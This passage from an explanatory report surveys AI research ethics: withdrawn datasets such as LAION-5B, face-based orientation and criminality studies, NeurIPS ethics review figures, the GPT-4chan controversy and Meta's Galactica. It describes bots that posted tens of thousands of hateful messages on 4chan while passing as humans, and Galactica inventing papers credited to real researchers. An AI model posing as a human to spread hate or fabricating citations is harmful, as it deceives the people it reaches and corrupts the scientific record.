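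Their search found some systems still using MS-Celeb-1M more than three years after Microsoft withdrew it. To tell whether use had declined, someone would have to revisit the original 21 repositories or repeat the earlier search.

### Why LAION-5B could come back

In 2022, the German non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, a free dataset for training image models. It contained links to more than five billion images, each with a caption. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material, and LAION took the dataset offline. In August 2024, LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version with 2,236 links removed.

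Critics had warned LAION much earlier. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit that Birhane also worked on, reported pornography, racist and sexist captions, and images of rape in the smaller LAION-400M. It recommended a licence restricted to non-commercial research and raised the problem of illegal images of children in even larger collections. LAION still published a dataset more than ten times as large. It acted quickly only once researchers had evidence of material that is a crime to possess, so the law probably mattered more to LAION than its reputation among researchers.

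LAION could repair the dataset partly because it distributed links rather than pictures, so it could delete an entry without handling the image. Child protection organisations also keep lists of hashes, digital fingerprints that identify known abuse images, and LAION could check its entries against these lists without anyone looking through billions of pictures. The known illegal links were a tiny share of the dataset, so it was almost as useful without them.

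None of this applied to the earlier datasets. No outside body had a list of the offensive pictures in Tiny Images. The objection to DukeMTMC covered the entire recording, so removing a small part would not have resolved it. Most people in MS-Celeb-1M had not been asked for consent, and Microsoft did not want to continue the project. Cleaning LAION-5B also did not resolve the question of consent, and hash matching can find only images that investigators already know about.

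It is unclear how many people still use the original LAION-5B. Anyone who downloaded the list before December 2023 can keep using it, and developers had already trained image models, including early versions of Stable Diffusion, on parts of it. ImageNet's history suggests that a cleaned version doesn't stop people from using the old one. Its team recommended removing more than 2,700 categories in December 2019, but *Multimodal datasets* found that Google was still training new models on the unfiltered version in 2021, and that the organisers of a major competition explicitly allowed its use.

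### The case against withdrawal

Some of the researchers who exposed these problems oppose withdrawal as the usual remedy. *Multimodal datasets* calls it "often the path of least resistance" and argues that it does little about the underlying faults. The auditors praised LAION for letting outsiders examine the kind of data that large companies keep private, and asked it to keep the dataset available to researchers. If a dataset has already shaped systems that people use, researchers may need it to find out why those systems fail.

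Withdrawals may also encourage secrecy. Prabhu and Birhane point to JFT-300M, a private Google collection of more than 300 million images. They found non-consensual pictures of children in Open Images, a related public dataset, and suspected that JFT-300M had similar problems. Outsiders could not audit JFT-300M as the pair had audited Tiny Images, so Google faced less risk of a public scandal. Developers that see critics force public datasets offline could reasonably decide to publish nothing about their own.

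This is a strong objection to deleting a dataset completely, but a weaker one to ending public downloads. An archive could preserve the evidence by keeping one copy and giving access only to approved auditors. The people filmed at Duke might object even to that, since they never agreed to it. But unrestricted copies were already circulating, so a controlled one would add little to their exposure.

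### Formal deprecation and conference rules

Several groups have proposed replacing silent takedowns with formal deprecation, a public notice that people should stop using a dataset, with the reasons. Luccioni and colleagues published a framework in 2022 that covers the reasons for the decision, a timeline, a way to appeal and a check at the point of publication. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) suggests that sites hosting datasets keep a permanent page with the deprecation report, even after the data has gone. This would address the lack of notices for MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC.

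Deprecation usually depends on the maker, who may have lost interest or disagree with the critics. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) therefore proposes letting government agencies, industry groups and public-interest organisations publish their own lists of deprecated benchmarks, with reasons. Narayanan, one of the Princeton researchers, proposed a similar role for a planned American research computing service. In *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts*, he calls the existing system "vigilante justice", because makers act only if journalists, campaigners or researchers cause a loud enough outcry. He wanted the service to notify a dataset's users of problems and to look more closely at plans for derived datasets and pre-trained models.

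Researchers gain little from looking after datasets once they are released. Dataset makers told Peng and colleagues that the field already undervalued dataset creation and that long-term responsibility for datasets would make the work less attractive. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* doubts that independent stewards would find funding or recognition in a profession that mainly rewards record-breaking results.

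Conferences have more power because researchers need to publish in them. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, tells authors in its code of ethics to confirm that a dataset's creators have not withdrawn it, and to avoid deprecated datasets except for audits or critical assessment. The exception partly addresses the objection about auditing. However, reviewers can apply the rule only if they recognise the data, which is difficult when a paper cites a derived dataset or uses a pre-trained model.

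There is little public evidence that conferences reject papers for using withdrawn datasets. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* reported in 2024 that datasets commonly remained in use after deprecation, including in peer-reviewed papers. One early case suggests that organisers sometimes respond. In a talk covered by Biometric Update's *Datasets driving facial recognition development fueled by data privacy violations*, Harvey said that an event planned around DukeMTMC at CVPR 2019, a leading computer vision conference, was cancelled because the dataset was in "legal limbo". The organisers replaced DukeMTMC with a re-identification dataset collected in China.

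## The paper on predicting crime from faces, and the ethics rules of conferences and publishers

The NeurIPS rule on withdrawn datasets is one of the ethics procedures that AI conferences have adopted since 2020. Before then, publishers dealt with objections to AI papers case by case, as they did in two disputes over software that infers private facts from people's faces.

### Sexual orientation from photographs, 2017

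In September 2017, The Economist reported on a study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University, who had trained software to guess from photographs whether people were gay or straight. According to KQED's *Study Claiming AI Can Detect Sexual Orientation Cleared for Publication*, they started with 130,741 public photographs from an American dating site and kept 35,326 clear ones of 14,776 people. A face recognition program turned each face into a set of numbers, and the researchers looked for patterns that matched the orientation people had declared on the site. Given one photograph of a gay man and one of a straight man, the model told them apart 81% of the time, compared with 71% for women. Human judges were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women.

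With five photographs per man, the model's rate rose to 91%, though this doesn't mean it would label 91% of men in the street correctly. In *Author Note*, Kosinski and Wang give the example of 1,000 men, 70 of whom are gay. Of the 100 men the model ranks as most likely to be gay, 47 would be gay and 53 straight, compared with seven gay men in a random 100. The model would therefore be wrong about many people but still useful to someone trying to find gay men.

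Two American gay rights groups, the Human Rights Campaign and GLAAD, called the research "junk science" and criticised its narrow, all-white sample. Other critics questioned what the software had detected. Wang and Kosinski had argued that their results supported a theory linking sexual orientation to hormones before birth. But Privacy International's *Questions continue about study claiming that AI can infer sexual orientation* describes a reanalysis in which a few yes-or-no questions about how people presented themselves worked almost as well as the software. Kosinski and Wang themselves reported that the lesbians in their sample tended to wear less eye makeup and the gay men to have less facial hair. These findings weaken the biological claim more than the warning about privacy, because a hostile government could use either grooming or facial structure to identify gay people.

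The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* had already accepted the paper, but the outcry led to an extra check. Shinobu Kitayama, one of the journal's editors, told The Outline that an ethical review was under way. The American Psychological Association, which publishes the journal, reviewed the documents showing that a university review board had vetted the study, and cleared the paper for publication by September 19. This review covered only part of the complaint, since many critics were worried about what other people would do with the method.

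Kosinski (2017), in *A Word from the Coauthor about a Recent Peer-Reviewed Study*, defended the work as a warning to the public. He wrote that governments and companies already used such technology, while the public, policymakers and scientists seemed unaware of the risk. He and his coauthor said they had thought hard about whether to publish. They had used only standard software and public data, which in their view gave no advantage to anyone who wanted to invade people's privacy. They also cited the precedent of a 2013 paper by Kosinski on what Facebook "Likes" reveal. Facebook stopped showing Likes publicly within weeks of that paper.

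A warning is most useful if the people at risk can do something about it. Facebook could change a setting, but Kosinski and Wang acknowledged that few people would cover their faces. They concluded that the safety of gay people would have to depend more on tolerance and human rights than on privacy. Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, rebuilt two of the models for a master's degree at the University of Pretoria. This supports Kosinski and Wang's claim that such models were easy for others to build, but also shows that publication prompted someone to build them.

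### Harrisburg University's announcement

In early May 2020, Harrisburg University of Science and Technology in Pennsylvania announced software that it said could predict whether someone was a criminal "based solely on a picture of their face". The university claimed 80% accuracy and "no racial bias", and said the software was meant to help police prevent crime. Biometric Update named the researchers as Jonathan Korn, a doctoral student who had served in the New York police, and two professors, Nathaniel Ashby and Roozbeh Sadeghian.

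After harsh criticism, the university took down the announcement, and Ashby said a new version would address the concerns. The new version was identical to the first, according to VentureBeat. The university said the paper would appear in a book series from Springer, part of the academic publisher Springer Nature.

The Coalition for Critical Technology, a group opposed to technologies that reinforce racism and inequality, responded with an open letter to Springer dated June 22. The group demanded that Springer withdraw the paper and condemn the use of criminal justice statistics to predict criminality, and that all publishers refuse to publish similar studies. VentureBeat counted more than 1,000 signatures, the BBC later reported 1,700, and International Business Times subsequently reported more than 2,200. The signatories included researchers at Harvard, MIT, Google and Microsoft.

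### Why arrest data cannot identify criminals

A program that learns to recognise criminals needs example faces labelled "criminal", and those labels come from the police and the courts. The coalition cited research showing that people of colour are treated more harshly than white people in similar situations at every stage of the legal process. The labels therefore record whom the police chose to stop and arrest as well as who broke the law. A program that reproduced the labels perfectly would also reproduce their bias, so high accuracy could not support the university's claim of "no racial bias".

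The Harrisburg paper was unpublished, so most signatories could judge it only by its title and the press release. A similar paper by Hashemi and Hall, which reported 97% accuracy, was already in print. Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) criticized that paper's experiment in detail in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*. The experiment's "criminal" photos were mugshots from an American government database. US police take a mugshot when they book someone after an arrest, before any court has decided whether the person is guilty.

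The "non-criminal" pictures came from five other collections and differed from the mugshots in ways that had nothing to do with faces. The mugshots were scans of printed photographs, all made with the same model of camera and saved in one file format. The other pictures were photographs of live people, taken with various cameras and saved in another format, and Hashemi and Hall had converted them from colour to grey. A program could score very well just by recognising scanned prints. Bowyer and colleagues illustrated this by training a simple program on 1,721 mugshots and the same number of pictures from Labeled Faces in the Wild. It accurately told the two sets apart without using anything unique to a person's face.

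Better photographs would not solve the problem. Bowyer and colleagues imagine photographs of one man taken before he ever thinks of a crime, after he decides to commit it, after he commits it, in prison and after his release. To label them, a developer has to assume either that the man was born a criminal or that an intention, an act or a verdict changed his face. Bowyer and colleagues conclude that no general version of the task can work.

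### What the letter can be credited with

Springer confirmed on Twitter on June 23 that it would not publish the paper. Two days later, it told VentureBeat that it had never accepted the paper. The authors had submitted it to a conference whose proceedings Springer was to publish. The series editor had decided to reject it on June 16 and told the authors on June 22. If these dates are right, the letter did not cause the rejection. The criticism in May might have influenced the decision, but Springer kept the details of the review confidential.

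The letter probably got Springer to disclose the rejection, which publishers seldom do. Harrisburg University also removed its second announcement, saying that the faculty involved had asked it to and were updating the paper "to address concerns". Springer did not say what it would do about the coalition's other two demands. As well as stopping the paper, the organisers wanted to show that scientific publishing rewards this kind of research, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI researchers say scientific publishers help perpetuate racist algorithms* (2020).

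Hashemi and Hall's paper is good evidence for that complaint, because it had passed peer review at the *Journal of Big Data*, another Springer Nature title. They later retracted it because, according to the notice, *Retraction to*, they had not sought approval from their ethics committee before using people's biometric data. The notice does not mention the paper's scientific faults. Wang and Kosinski's paper survived a much louder outcry because they had such approval. In both cases the publisher had a clear rule about permission to do the research, but no comparable rule for deciding whether the finished work was too harmful to publish.

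### NeurIPS begins to ask about harm

NeurIPS had started to write rules of that kind before the Harrisburg dispute. Its 2020 call for papers required every author to discuss the "broader impact" of the work, including its possible bad effects on society. In the call, quoted in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, the conference also warned that it might reject a paper on ethical grounds whatever its scientific quality. But it would not reject a paper because of the statement alone, and authors could write that the question did not apply if their work was very theoretical.

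In a survey reported in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact* (2020), more than 75% of respondents who had submitted papers believed that reviewers ignored the broader impact statements completely, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge them. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research* sorted 300 of the statements by theme. This kind of study can show which harms authors were willing to mention, but not whether writing about them changed anyone's plans.

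In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist and expanded the ethics review it had tried out the year before. Ethics specialists would now examine papers that reviewers flagged for ethical problems, whereas in 2020 they had examined only flagged papers that had also done well in technical review.

| Year | Papers sent for ethics review | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13 | 4 rejected, 7 accepted on condition of changes |
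| 2021 | 265 | 1 rejected, 8 accepted on condition of changes |
| 2022 | 500 | Ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditional acceptance for 4 |
| 2023 | 502 | NeurIPS reported no number of rejections |

The 2021 figures come from *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) and cover the 9,122 papers in the main programme. All eight conditionally accepted papers were later accepted in full. The chairs rejected the ninth paper because its authors could not have made the necessary changes by the final deadline. A separate programme for datasets rejected one more paper, partly on ethical grounds.

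*Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports 419 flagged papers in the main programme and 81 in the datasets programme. The four most serious cases were all about datasets. NeurIPS (2023) later gave a slightly lower 2022 total of 474, and reported that 3.77% of submissions were flagged in 2023.

### How consistently reviewers flagged papers

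Whether a paper went to ethics review in 2021 depended heavily on who read it. Of the papers sent to review, 97% had been flagged by only one reviewer. In an experiment, two independent committees assessed the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. If the committees had flagged papers at random, the expected overlap would have been even smaller, at about 0.6 papers.

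The specialists also disagreed on about 26% of the papers that two of them reviewed. Both saw an ethical problem in about 39%, and neither did in about 35%. These figures are calculated from percentages that Bengio and colleagues report. Some reviewers had flagged papers simply because they disliked them. Others had overlooked face-generation projects and papers using withdrawn datasets, which the chairs found only through a late keyword search.

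Authors withdrew 29% of flagged papers, compared with 20% of all submissions. A few may have withdrawn because of the ethical criticism, but the gap would appear anyway if reviewers tended to flag papers they already thought weak.

NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 21,575 submissions, up from 9,467 in 2020. If reviewers had flagged 3.2% of them, the 2023 rate for the main programme, the specialists would have had about 690 papers to examine.

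### The rules in 2026

NeurIPS adopted a full code of ethics in 2023. In its current handbook, NeurIPS (2026) requires the checklist but no separate section on broader impacts, although authors must still consider possible harms. Under the code, authors should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as requiring users to agree to a code of conduct first. NeurIPS can respond to violations by revoking a paper's publication, informing other conferences and notifying the author's employer.

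Despite these penalties, NeurIPS (2026) says in its call for ethics reviewers that the review is neither disciplinary nor punitive. The reviewers advise the programme committee, which alone decides whether to accept a paper. The committee may reject a paper for a gross violation, but it rarely does, and in past cases it invited the authors to revise and resubmit. The conference does not publicly identify flagged papers. This protects authors whom reviewers flag by mistake, but it also means that a flag does little or no harm to an author's reputation.

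Other conferences have similar procedures. At the 2021 meeting of NAACL, a North American conference on language technology, reviewers sent 143 of 1,797 main-programme papers to an ethics committee, and the organisers eventually rejected one (NAACL, 2021). In NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021), they called the process valuable but very difficult to carry out, and argued that most of the review should happen before authors submit. By the time a conference sees a paper, the authors have already collected the data and built the model. An internal review can change a project while it is under way, and Luccioni and colleagues report that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford set up such reviews and cited NeurIPS as a reason.

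### Work that needs no acceptance

Conference rules bind only people who want a conference to accept their work. In 2016, Wu and Zhang posted a preprint (a paper that has not been peer reviewed) that claimed 89.5% accuracy at telling criminals from other people by their identity photographs. When critics objected, Wu and Zhang posted a defence, *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (2016). Neither needed an editor's permission. Wang and Kosinski's study was also available as a preprint while the American Psychological Association was still checking it, and Harrisburg University got worldwide attention with a press release about an unpublished paper.

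NeurIPS gives authors a template for posting preprints, so a paper can be online before it is reviewed. Companies that announce models on their own websites and hobbyists who upload them to Hugging Face don't have to fill in a conference checklist. The rules therefore have the most influence over academics and corporate researchers who need conference papers for their careers.

### Whether ethics review polices topics

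Some researchers object that ethics review lets reviewers keep out subjects they dislike, and the inconsistent flagging in 2021 gives this objection some support. Bengio and colleagues reply that their goal was "not to police submissions, but instead to prompt reflection". The small number of rejections supports their reply, as the specialists usually just asked authors to discuss a problem in the paper.

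The written rules do restrict some topics. NeurIPS does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. Under its code, surveillance also should not be used to predict characteristics such as race or sexuality. A strict reviewer could cite that rule against a study like Wang and Kosinski's, while a lenient one could accept their argument that they were exposing a danger in existing technology.

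The coalition openly wanted publishers to exclude a topic. Bowyer and colleagues give a good justification for excluding papers on predicting crime from faces, since a journal that rejects a paper on an impossible task is making an ordinary scientific judgement. The same argument does not work for sexual orientation, because the people in Wang and Kosinski's photographs had stated their own orientation, so the software had something real to predict. An editor who rejected that study on ethical grounds would have to argue that the danger to gay people outweighed the value of warning them.

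## GPT-4chan and the letter of censure, 2022

Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine learning researcher, had a large YouTube audience for his videos explaining AI papers, so he could publicize his work without a conference accepting it. On June 3, 2022, he released a video about GPT-4chan, a language model he had built to imitate one of the most hateful forums on the internet. He also put the model online for anyone to download.

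Kilcher had started with GPT-J, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. He fine-tuned it on a public dataset of about 134.5 million posts from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan, where many users post racist, antisemitic and misogynist messages. He then used the model to run bots that posted on /pol/ without disclosing that they were bots.

The bots posted more than 30,000 messages. On one day they posted about 15,000, which Kilcher said was over 10% of everything on the board. *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* (Mellor, 2022) describes how users argued over whether the posts came from a government agent or a whole team. Users eventually identified the bots by their empty posts. The model had learned from people who posted a picture with no text, but the bots could not post pictures. After Kilcher switched them off,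 users went on accusing each other of being bots.

Kilcher published the weights on Hugging Face, along with code for running the model on a server and a website where visitors could try it. He announced all this on Reddit in *This is the worst AI ever*. He did not publish the code for the bots. The documentation warned that the model would probably produce hate speech and advised against using it in the real world without strict limits.

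### From discussion to a block

Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before the release. The company was working on a gating feature, but it wasn't ready. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face employee, later wrote that the company probably should have asked Kilcher to wait, according to an account of the controversy in The Gradient (2022). Nobody knows whether Kilcher would have agreed, but Connor Leahy had given up his plan to release a copy of GPT-2 after a few conversations.

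Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher in Australia, publicly alerted a Hugging Face researcher on the day of the release. Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student at the University of Vermont, opened a thread on the model's page called *Decision to Post*. She had tried the demo four times with harmless tweets as prompts. One reply was a racial slur, and a prompt about climate change produced an antisemitic conspiracy theory.

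Oakden-Rayner did not object to building and testing such a model. She wanted Hugging Face to control access as medical databases do, which often require researchers to register, describe their project and sign an agreement before downloading anything. Kilcher replied that Hugging Face was only storing the model. He asked for an example of actual harm that people could not have caused with GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words.

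Three days after the release, Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, joined the discussion and called the bot experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate". He said that staff had decided after much debate to keep the model, on condition that the video and documentation carried clear warnings and that the tool for running the model on the page was switched off. He thought the model could help researchers study the limits of existing tests and the effect of 4chan text, which was already in the training data of some large models.

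Several users replied that switching off the tool did not address the main danger, because someone who wanted to flood a forum would download the weights and automate the posting, as Kilcher had done. They asked Hugging Face to remove the model at least until the gate was ready. On June 7, Delangue announced that engineers had rushed out a first version of the gate and applied it to GPT-4chan.

Hugging Face soon replaced the gate with a complete block. Delangue confirmed this to the magazine Vice for *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022). Hugging Face later announced that the block would stay. In a statement quoted by the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, it explained that it had found no licence or gate that would ensure people used the model only for research.

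Criticism from researchers had therefore changed the company's decision twice within days, though no rule required either change. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* describes the rules that Hugging Face wrote afterwards. The policy of August 2022 set guidelines for comments, but for models and datasets it only invited public discussion. In June 2023, the company adopted a single list of restrictions for all content, covering material that promotes hate speech or harasses people. Staff would also consider where a model came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it.

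Hugging Face had built the gate hurriedly in response to one prank, but other developers began to use it too, and it became an ordinary way to release a model with conditions. The makers of StarCoder, a model that writes computer code, used it to require people to accept a licence and share their contact details before downloading.

One anonymous user objected to the block, arguing that "a model is a tool". A hate speech generator does have legitimate uses, such as producing examples to train detection software. But The Gradient lists four research projects that trained generators for this purpose, and none of them released the model itself.

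### Copies and successors

People had downloaded GPT-4chan more than 1,400 times before the block. One of them wrote in the Hugging Face thread that he had copied the files to two other sites because he thought the model should be allowed. Others shared links to copies on Twitter, Reddit, Hacker News and Kilcher's own Discord server.

Some copies were easy to find well after the controversy. The manual for text-generation-webui, a program for running language models on a personal computer, has a page called *GPT-4chan*. Because Hugging Face had shut the model down, the page has instructions for downloading either of two versions elsewhere and installing it. The block made the model less visible and slightly harder to get, but anyone able to follow short instructions could still run it, though there is no count of how many people did.

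New models of the same kind took longer to appear. In early 2025, a developer called v2ray published *GPT4chan-8B* on Hugging Face under a permissive licence, and there was also a larger version. The announcement, *GPT4chan Series Release*, said nobody had seriously tried to fine-tune a model on 4chan posts for a long time after the original. The training data left out /pol/. Another developer, frzr-labs, rebuilt GPT-4chan on a newer model as *Yotsuba*, but offers it only to verified researchers, institutions and safety teams, which is close to what Oakden-Rayner had asked for.

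The outcry might have deterred other developers, which would explain the long gap. It might equally be that few people wanted such a model, or that those who did were satisfied with the copies. The dataset was public throughout, so anyone determined could have trained another model privately.

### What the letter condemned

On June 21, about two weeks after Hugging Face blocked the model, two Stanford professors, computer scientist Percy Liang and political scientist Rob Reich, circulated a statement titled "Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan". By July 5, it had 360 signatories, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in the field.

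Liang and Reich conceded that AI researchers lacked shared norms for developing and deploying large language models, but argued that researchers should still condemn clearly irresponsible practices. They also accepted that someone could have good reasons to train a model on toxic text, for example to detect or understand it. But they wrote that Kilcher's decision to deploy the bot failed "any test of reasonableness". The bot had posted tens of thousands of hateful messages without identifying itself as a bot. They wrote that his actions deserved censure and undermined the responsible practice of AI science.

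Since the letter concedes that there was no established norm against releasing the model, its case for censuring Kilcher depends on the deception. Researchers may disagree about when to publish weights, but rules against experimenting on people without their knowledge are much older than language models. Oakden-Rayner had already argued that no ethics board would approve a plan to expose forum users, some of them probably teenagers, to thousands of discriminatory messages without telling them.

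Liang and Reich mentioned that Kilcher had released the model, but they mainly criticized his bots. This focus made the letter easier to defend but less useful as a precedent. The letter clearly condemned secretly posting hate speech with a bot, but it was less clear whether uploading the same weights, with warnings and without the bots, also deserved censure.

The only request in the letter was for signatures. It contained no call for Kilcher to apologise, for employers to avoid him or for Hugging Face to change its rules. Its only sanction was harm to Kilcher's reputation, and it cannot have caused the takedown because the model was already blocked.

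At least 50 signatories listed Google (including DeepMind), Microsoft, Meta, Apple or Amazon as their employer. Three more worked at OpenAI, including Miles Brundage, its head of policy research. AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank* also lists employees of IBM, Samsung, Intel and Cisco among the signatories. Most of the others were academics. Antonis Papasavva, who led the work on the dataset Kilcher used, also signed.

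### Kilcher's defence

Before the letter appeared, Kilcher defended himself to Vice, saying that he was a YouTuber, not an academic, and that the project was "a prank and light-hearted trolling". He had limited how long the bots ran and had kept their code private. He said their posts were among the mildest on /pol/, where people expected bots and foul language. He had published the model so that others could reproduce his results.

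GPT-4chan scored slightly higher than GPT-3 and GPT-J on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common false beliefs. In his video, Kilcher announced that training on 4chan made a model more truthful, though he later said the result exposed a weakness in the test. In *Automated Trolling*, Vee (2022) considered this a legitimate contribution to AI research.

Andrey Kurenkov, a Stanford doctoral student who later signed the letter, gave the most detailed reply, in The Gradient. On the multiple-choice part of TruthfulQA, all three models did worse than random guessing. Fine-tuning could therefore raise a model's score by making it forget some misconceptions and answer more randomly. In the part where models write their own answers, an irrelevant reply can count as truthful because it asserts nothing false. The test may well have been flawed, but Kilcher could have shown this without giving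 everyone the weights. He was already asking researchers to contact him for records of the bots' conversations, and he could have shared the model the same way.

Kurenkov also thought Kilcher understated how much he had helped potential imitators. Someone could build a similar bot from GPT-J, but they would first have to find the data and train the model. Kilcher had done both and had published code for running the trained model. He made the final step harder by keeping the bots' code private, but the earlier steps would have stopped many people who had some programming skill but no experience with AI.

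The claim that he wasn't an academic explains why no ethics board had reviewed the project, but not why the people on /pol/ deserved less protection. It also helps explain why criticism affected him so little. By mid-June, his video had about 143,000 views, making it his fifth most popular, and viewers mostly liked it. Commenters on Reddit's machine learning forum were also generally positive. Messages on his Discord server suggest he had expected AI ethics researchers to react badly, and during the dispute he tweeted that they were "just mad I Rick rolled them", a reference to an internet prank.

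### Whether anyone was harmed

Nobody identified a particular person GPT-4chan had hurt. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the alleged victims in *Incident 259* only as "internet social platform users". Kilcher repeatedly asked his critics for a concrete instance of harm, and complained that they used the word "harm" as if it were magic.

Roman Ring, a DeepMind engineer who also signed the letter, argued that the bots had obviously reinforced the opinions on /pol/ and might have pushed someone further towards extremism. This is plausible but almost impossible to check on an anonymous forum, where the bots' 30,000 messages were mixed in with a much larger number of similar ones. Kurenkov gave a better answer, comparing Kilcher's argument to publishing a kit for spreading malicious software and declaring it safe a few days later because nobody had yet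 reported an attack. Because released weights cannot be recalled, it is too late to prevent harm once there is proof of it.

That argument justifies caution about the release, but it would also apply to many other open-weight models, including GPT-J. The critics could object to the bots without proving that the bots had harmed anyone. Research ethics requires consent because people are entitled to decide whether to take part in an experiment, even one that turns out to be harmless.

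The controversy hurt one identifiable person, Oakden-Rayner, who received transphobic and other hateful messages after criticising Kilcher. Kilcher condemned the messages. Informal sanctions depend on someone being willing to speak up first, and her experience may have made others less willing.

### One person and many institutions

Some researchers disliked both the release and the letter. Dustin Tran, a senior researcher at Google Brain, told his followers that he opposed the unrestricted deployment of GPT-4chan. But he also said, in remarks quoted by Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*, that a letter condemning a single independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour". He thought there must be more civil and practical approaches.

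The signatories' best defense is that critics had already argued with Kilcher in public for more than two weeks, and that his project had no university or review board to which they could complain. The letter's requests were also modest. Still, a text signed by hundreds of people is a heavier sanction than the same text published by one critic. Before the letter, Kurenkov had written that he hoped his article would not lead to further criticism of Kilcher, and that criticism does little good when controversy was the goal.

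A related criticism is that companies received no similar letters. Vee describes the signatories as a few hundred credentialed researchers addressing thousands or perhaps millions of enthusiasts who use free tools. She asks whether the makers of those tools also merited censure, since Kilcher had relied on an open model, a published dataset and a hosting site. She also recalls that Google had dismissed two of its researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Employees of large companies risked little by condemning a YouTuber but could lose their jobs for condemning their employer.

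Signatories could answer that they were objecting to an unusual act, since training a model on hateful posts and then secretly using it to post more of them is different from making a general tool. AI Business compares the case with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting offensive tweets in 2016 after users from 4chan manipulated it. Tay was openly a chatbot, though, and Microsoft apologised for what it had posted. The signatories' argument would justify the letter about Kilcher, but it does not show that they would have signed one about a comparable act by their employers.

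### The review board that Liang and Reich had proposed

On May 17, five weeks before the letter, Liang and Reich had published a proposal with two colleagues that was mainly about companies. In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) observed that each developer of large models was setting its own release policy. Meta and EleutherAI published models openly, OpenAI let people send requests to models on its own servers, and Google had released only papers about its largest models. Liang and his colleagues warned that a single developer could cause serious harm by releasing an unsafe model, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

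Liang and colleagues wanted a review board with members from universities, companies and civil society. A developer would announce which model it was willing to share. Researchers would then submit a two- or three-page proposal stating what access they needed and how they would manage the risks. At least three board members, including the developer, would review the proposal, and the board would recommend approving, rejecting or delaying it. The developer would make the final decision, but everyone could see when it had ignored the board's advice. Norms would develop gradually from individual decisions.

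Such a board might have provided the kind of access control that Hugging Face could not find for GPT-4chan, because people would have checked each researcher's purpose. But it would have worked only if Kilcher had chosen to use it. The proposal covered access for outside researchers and explicitly excluded public deployment, so it would not have applied to the bots.

The board does not appear to have been set up. In early 2023, AI researchers still had no standards body, and no one regularly brought them together to discuss safe release. Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs had published best practices for deploying language models in June 2022, but Brookings, an American think tank, described them as far from binding and not widely adopted.

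The Bulwark's *How AI Is Being Transformed by ‘Foundation Models’* found Reich's case for professional norms compelling, arguing that norms can deter people where the law is weak. It acknowledged that norms had not stopped He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who produced gene-edited babies. His employer fired him and a court sent him to prison, but the people who signed the letter about Kilcher could only express disapproval.

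## Galactica, withdrawn after three days, and ChatGPT, two weeks later

On November 15, 2022, five months after the letter about GPT-4chan, Meta released a language model called Galactica and let the public try it on a website. Researchers immediately criticised the model, which this time came from one of the world's largest companies. Meta took the website down on November 17.

Galactica came from a team of about eight people at Papers with Code, a site Meta had bought in 2019 that matches research papers with their code. The team wanted to help scientists cope with the flood of new papers. Search engines can only point to documents, but a model trained on the scientific literature might combine their contents. In *Galactica* (2022), Taylor, Kardas and colleagues called this "a new interface for science". They trained the model on 106 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 83% of which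 came from 48 million papers. The rest included computer code, encyclopedias, chemical formulas and protein sequences. On a test of difficult mathematics problems, the largest version scored 20.4%, compared with 8.8% for a much larger Google model.

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2022), in *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism of the work*, quotes Meta's promise that Galactica could summarise papers, solve mathematics problems and "generate Wiki articles". Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, tweeted that anyone who typed in some text would get "a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything".

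The team's paper was more cautious. On TruthfulQA, the test of common false beliefs that Kilcher had used for GPT-4chan, the largest Galactica model chose the right answer 26% of the time. This was better than two other open models, but Taylor and colleagues called it low. They also wrote that developers would need a way to verify a model's output before using it in products. The demo displayed a warning with everything it produced that the text might be unreliable.

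### What testers found

Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, asked Galactica about subjects he knew well. He wrote on Twitter that in every case the answer was "wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative". AI Business' *Meta’s Galactica AI Criticized as ‘Dangerous’ for Science* describes two of his examples. When he asked about making 3D models of clothed people from a picture or video, the demo cited a paper and a code repository that did not exist and attributed them to Albert Pumarola, a real researcher at Meta. It also wrote an abstract for a nonexistent paper that it attributed to Thiemo Alldieck, a real researcher at Google.

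Black expected such references to slip into real papers, where other authors would copy them. A warning label would not help, because nobody reading the text later would see it.

Other testers had similar results. Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, calculated that 85% of an encyclopedia article Galactica wrote about him was false, according to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022). Researchers writing in The Conversation found that Galactica used the right buzzwords from their fields but mixed up the details of related algorithms. Someone also got it to write a history of bears in space, which was harmless because anyone could see it was false, but only a specialist would notice a mistake about an algorithm.

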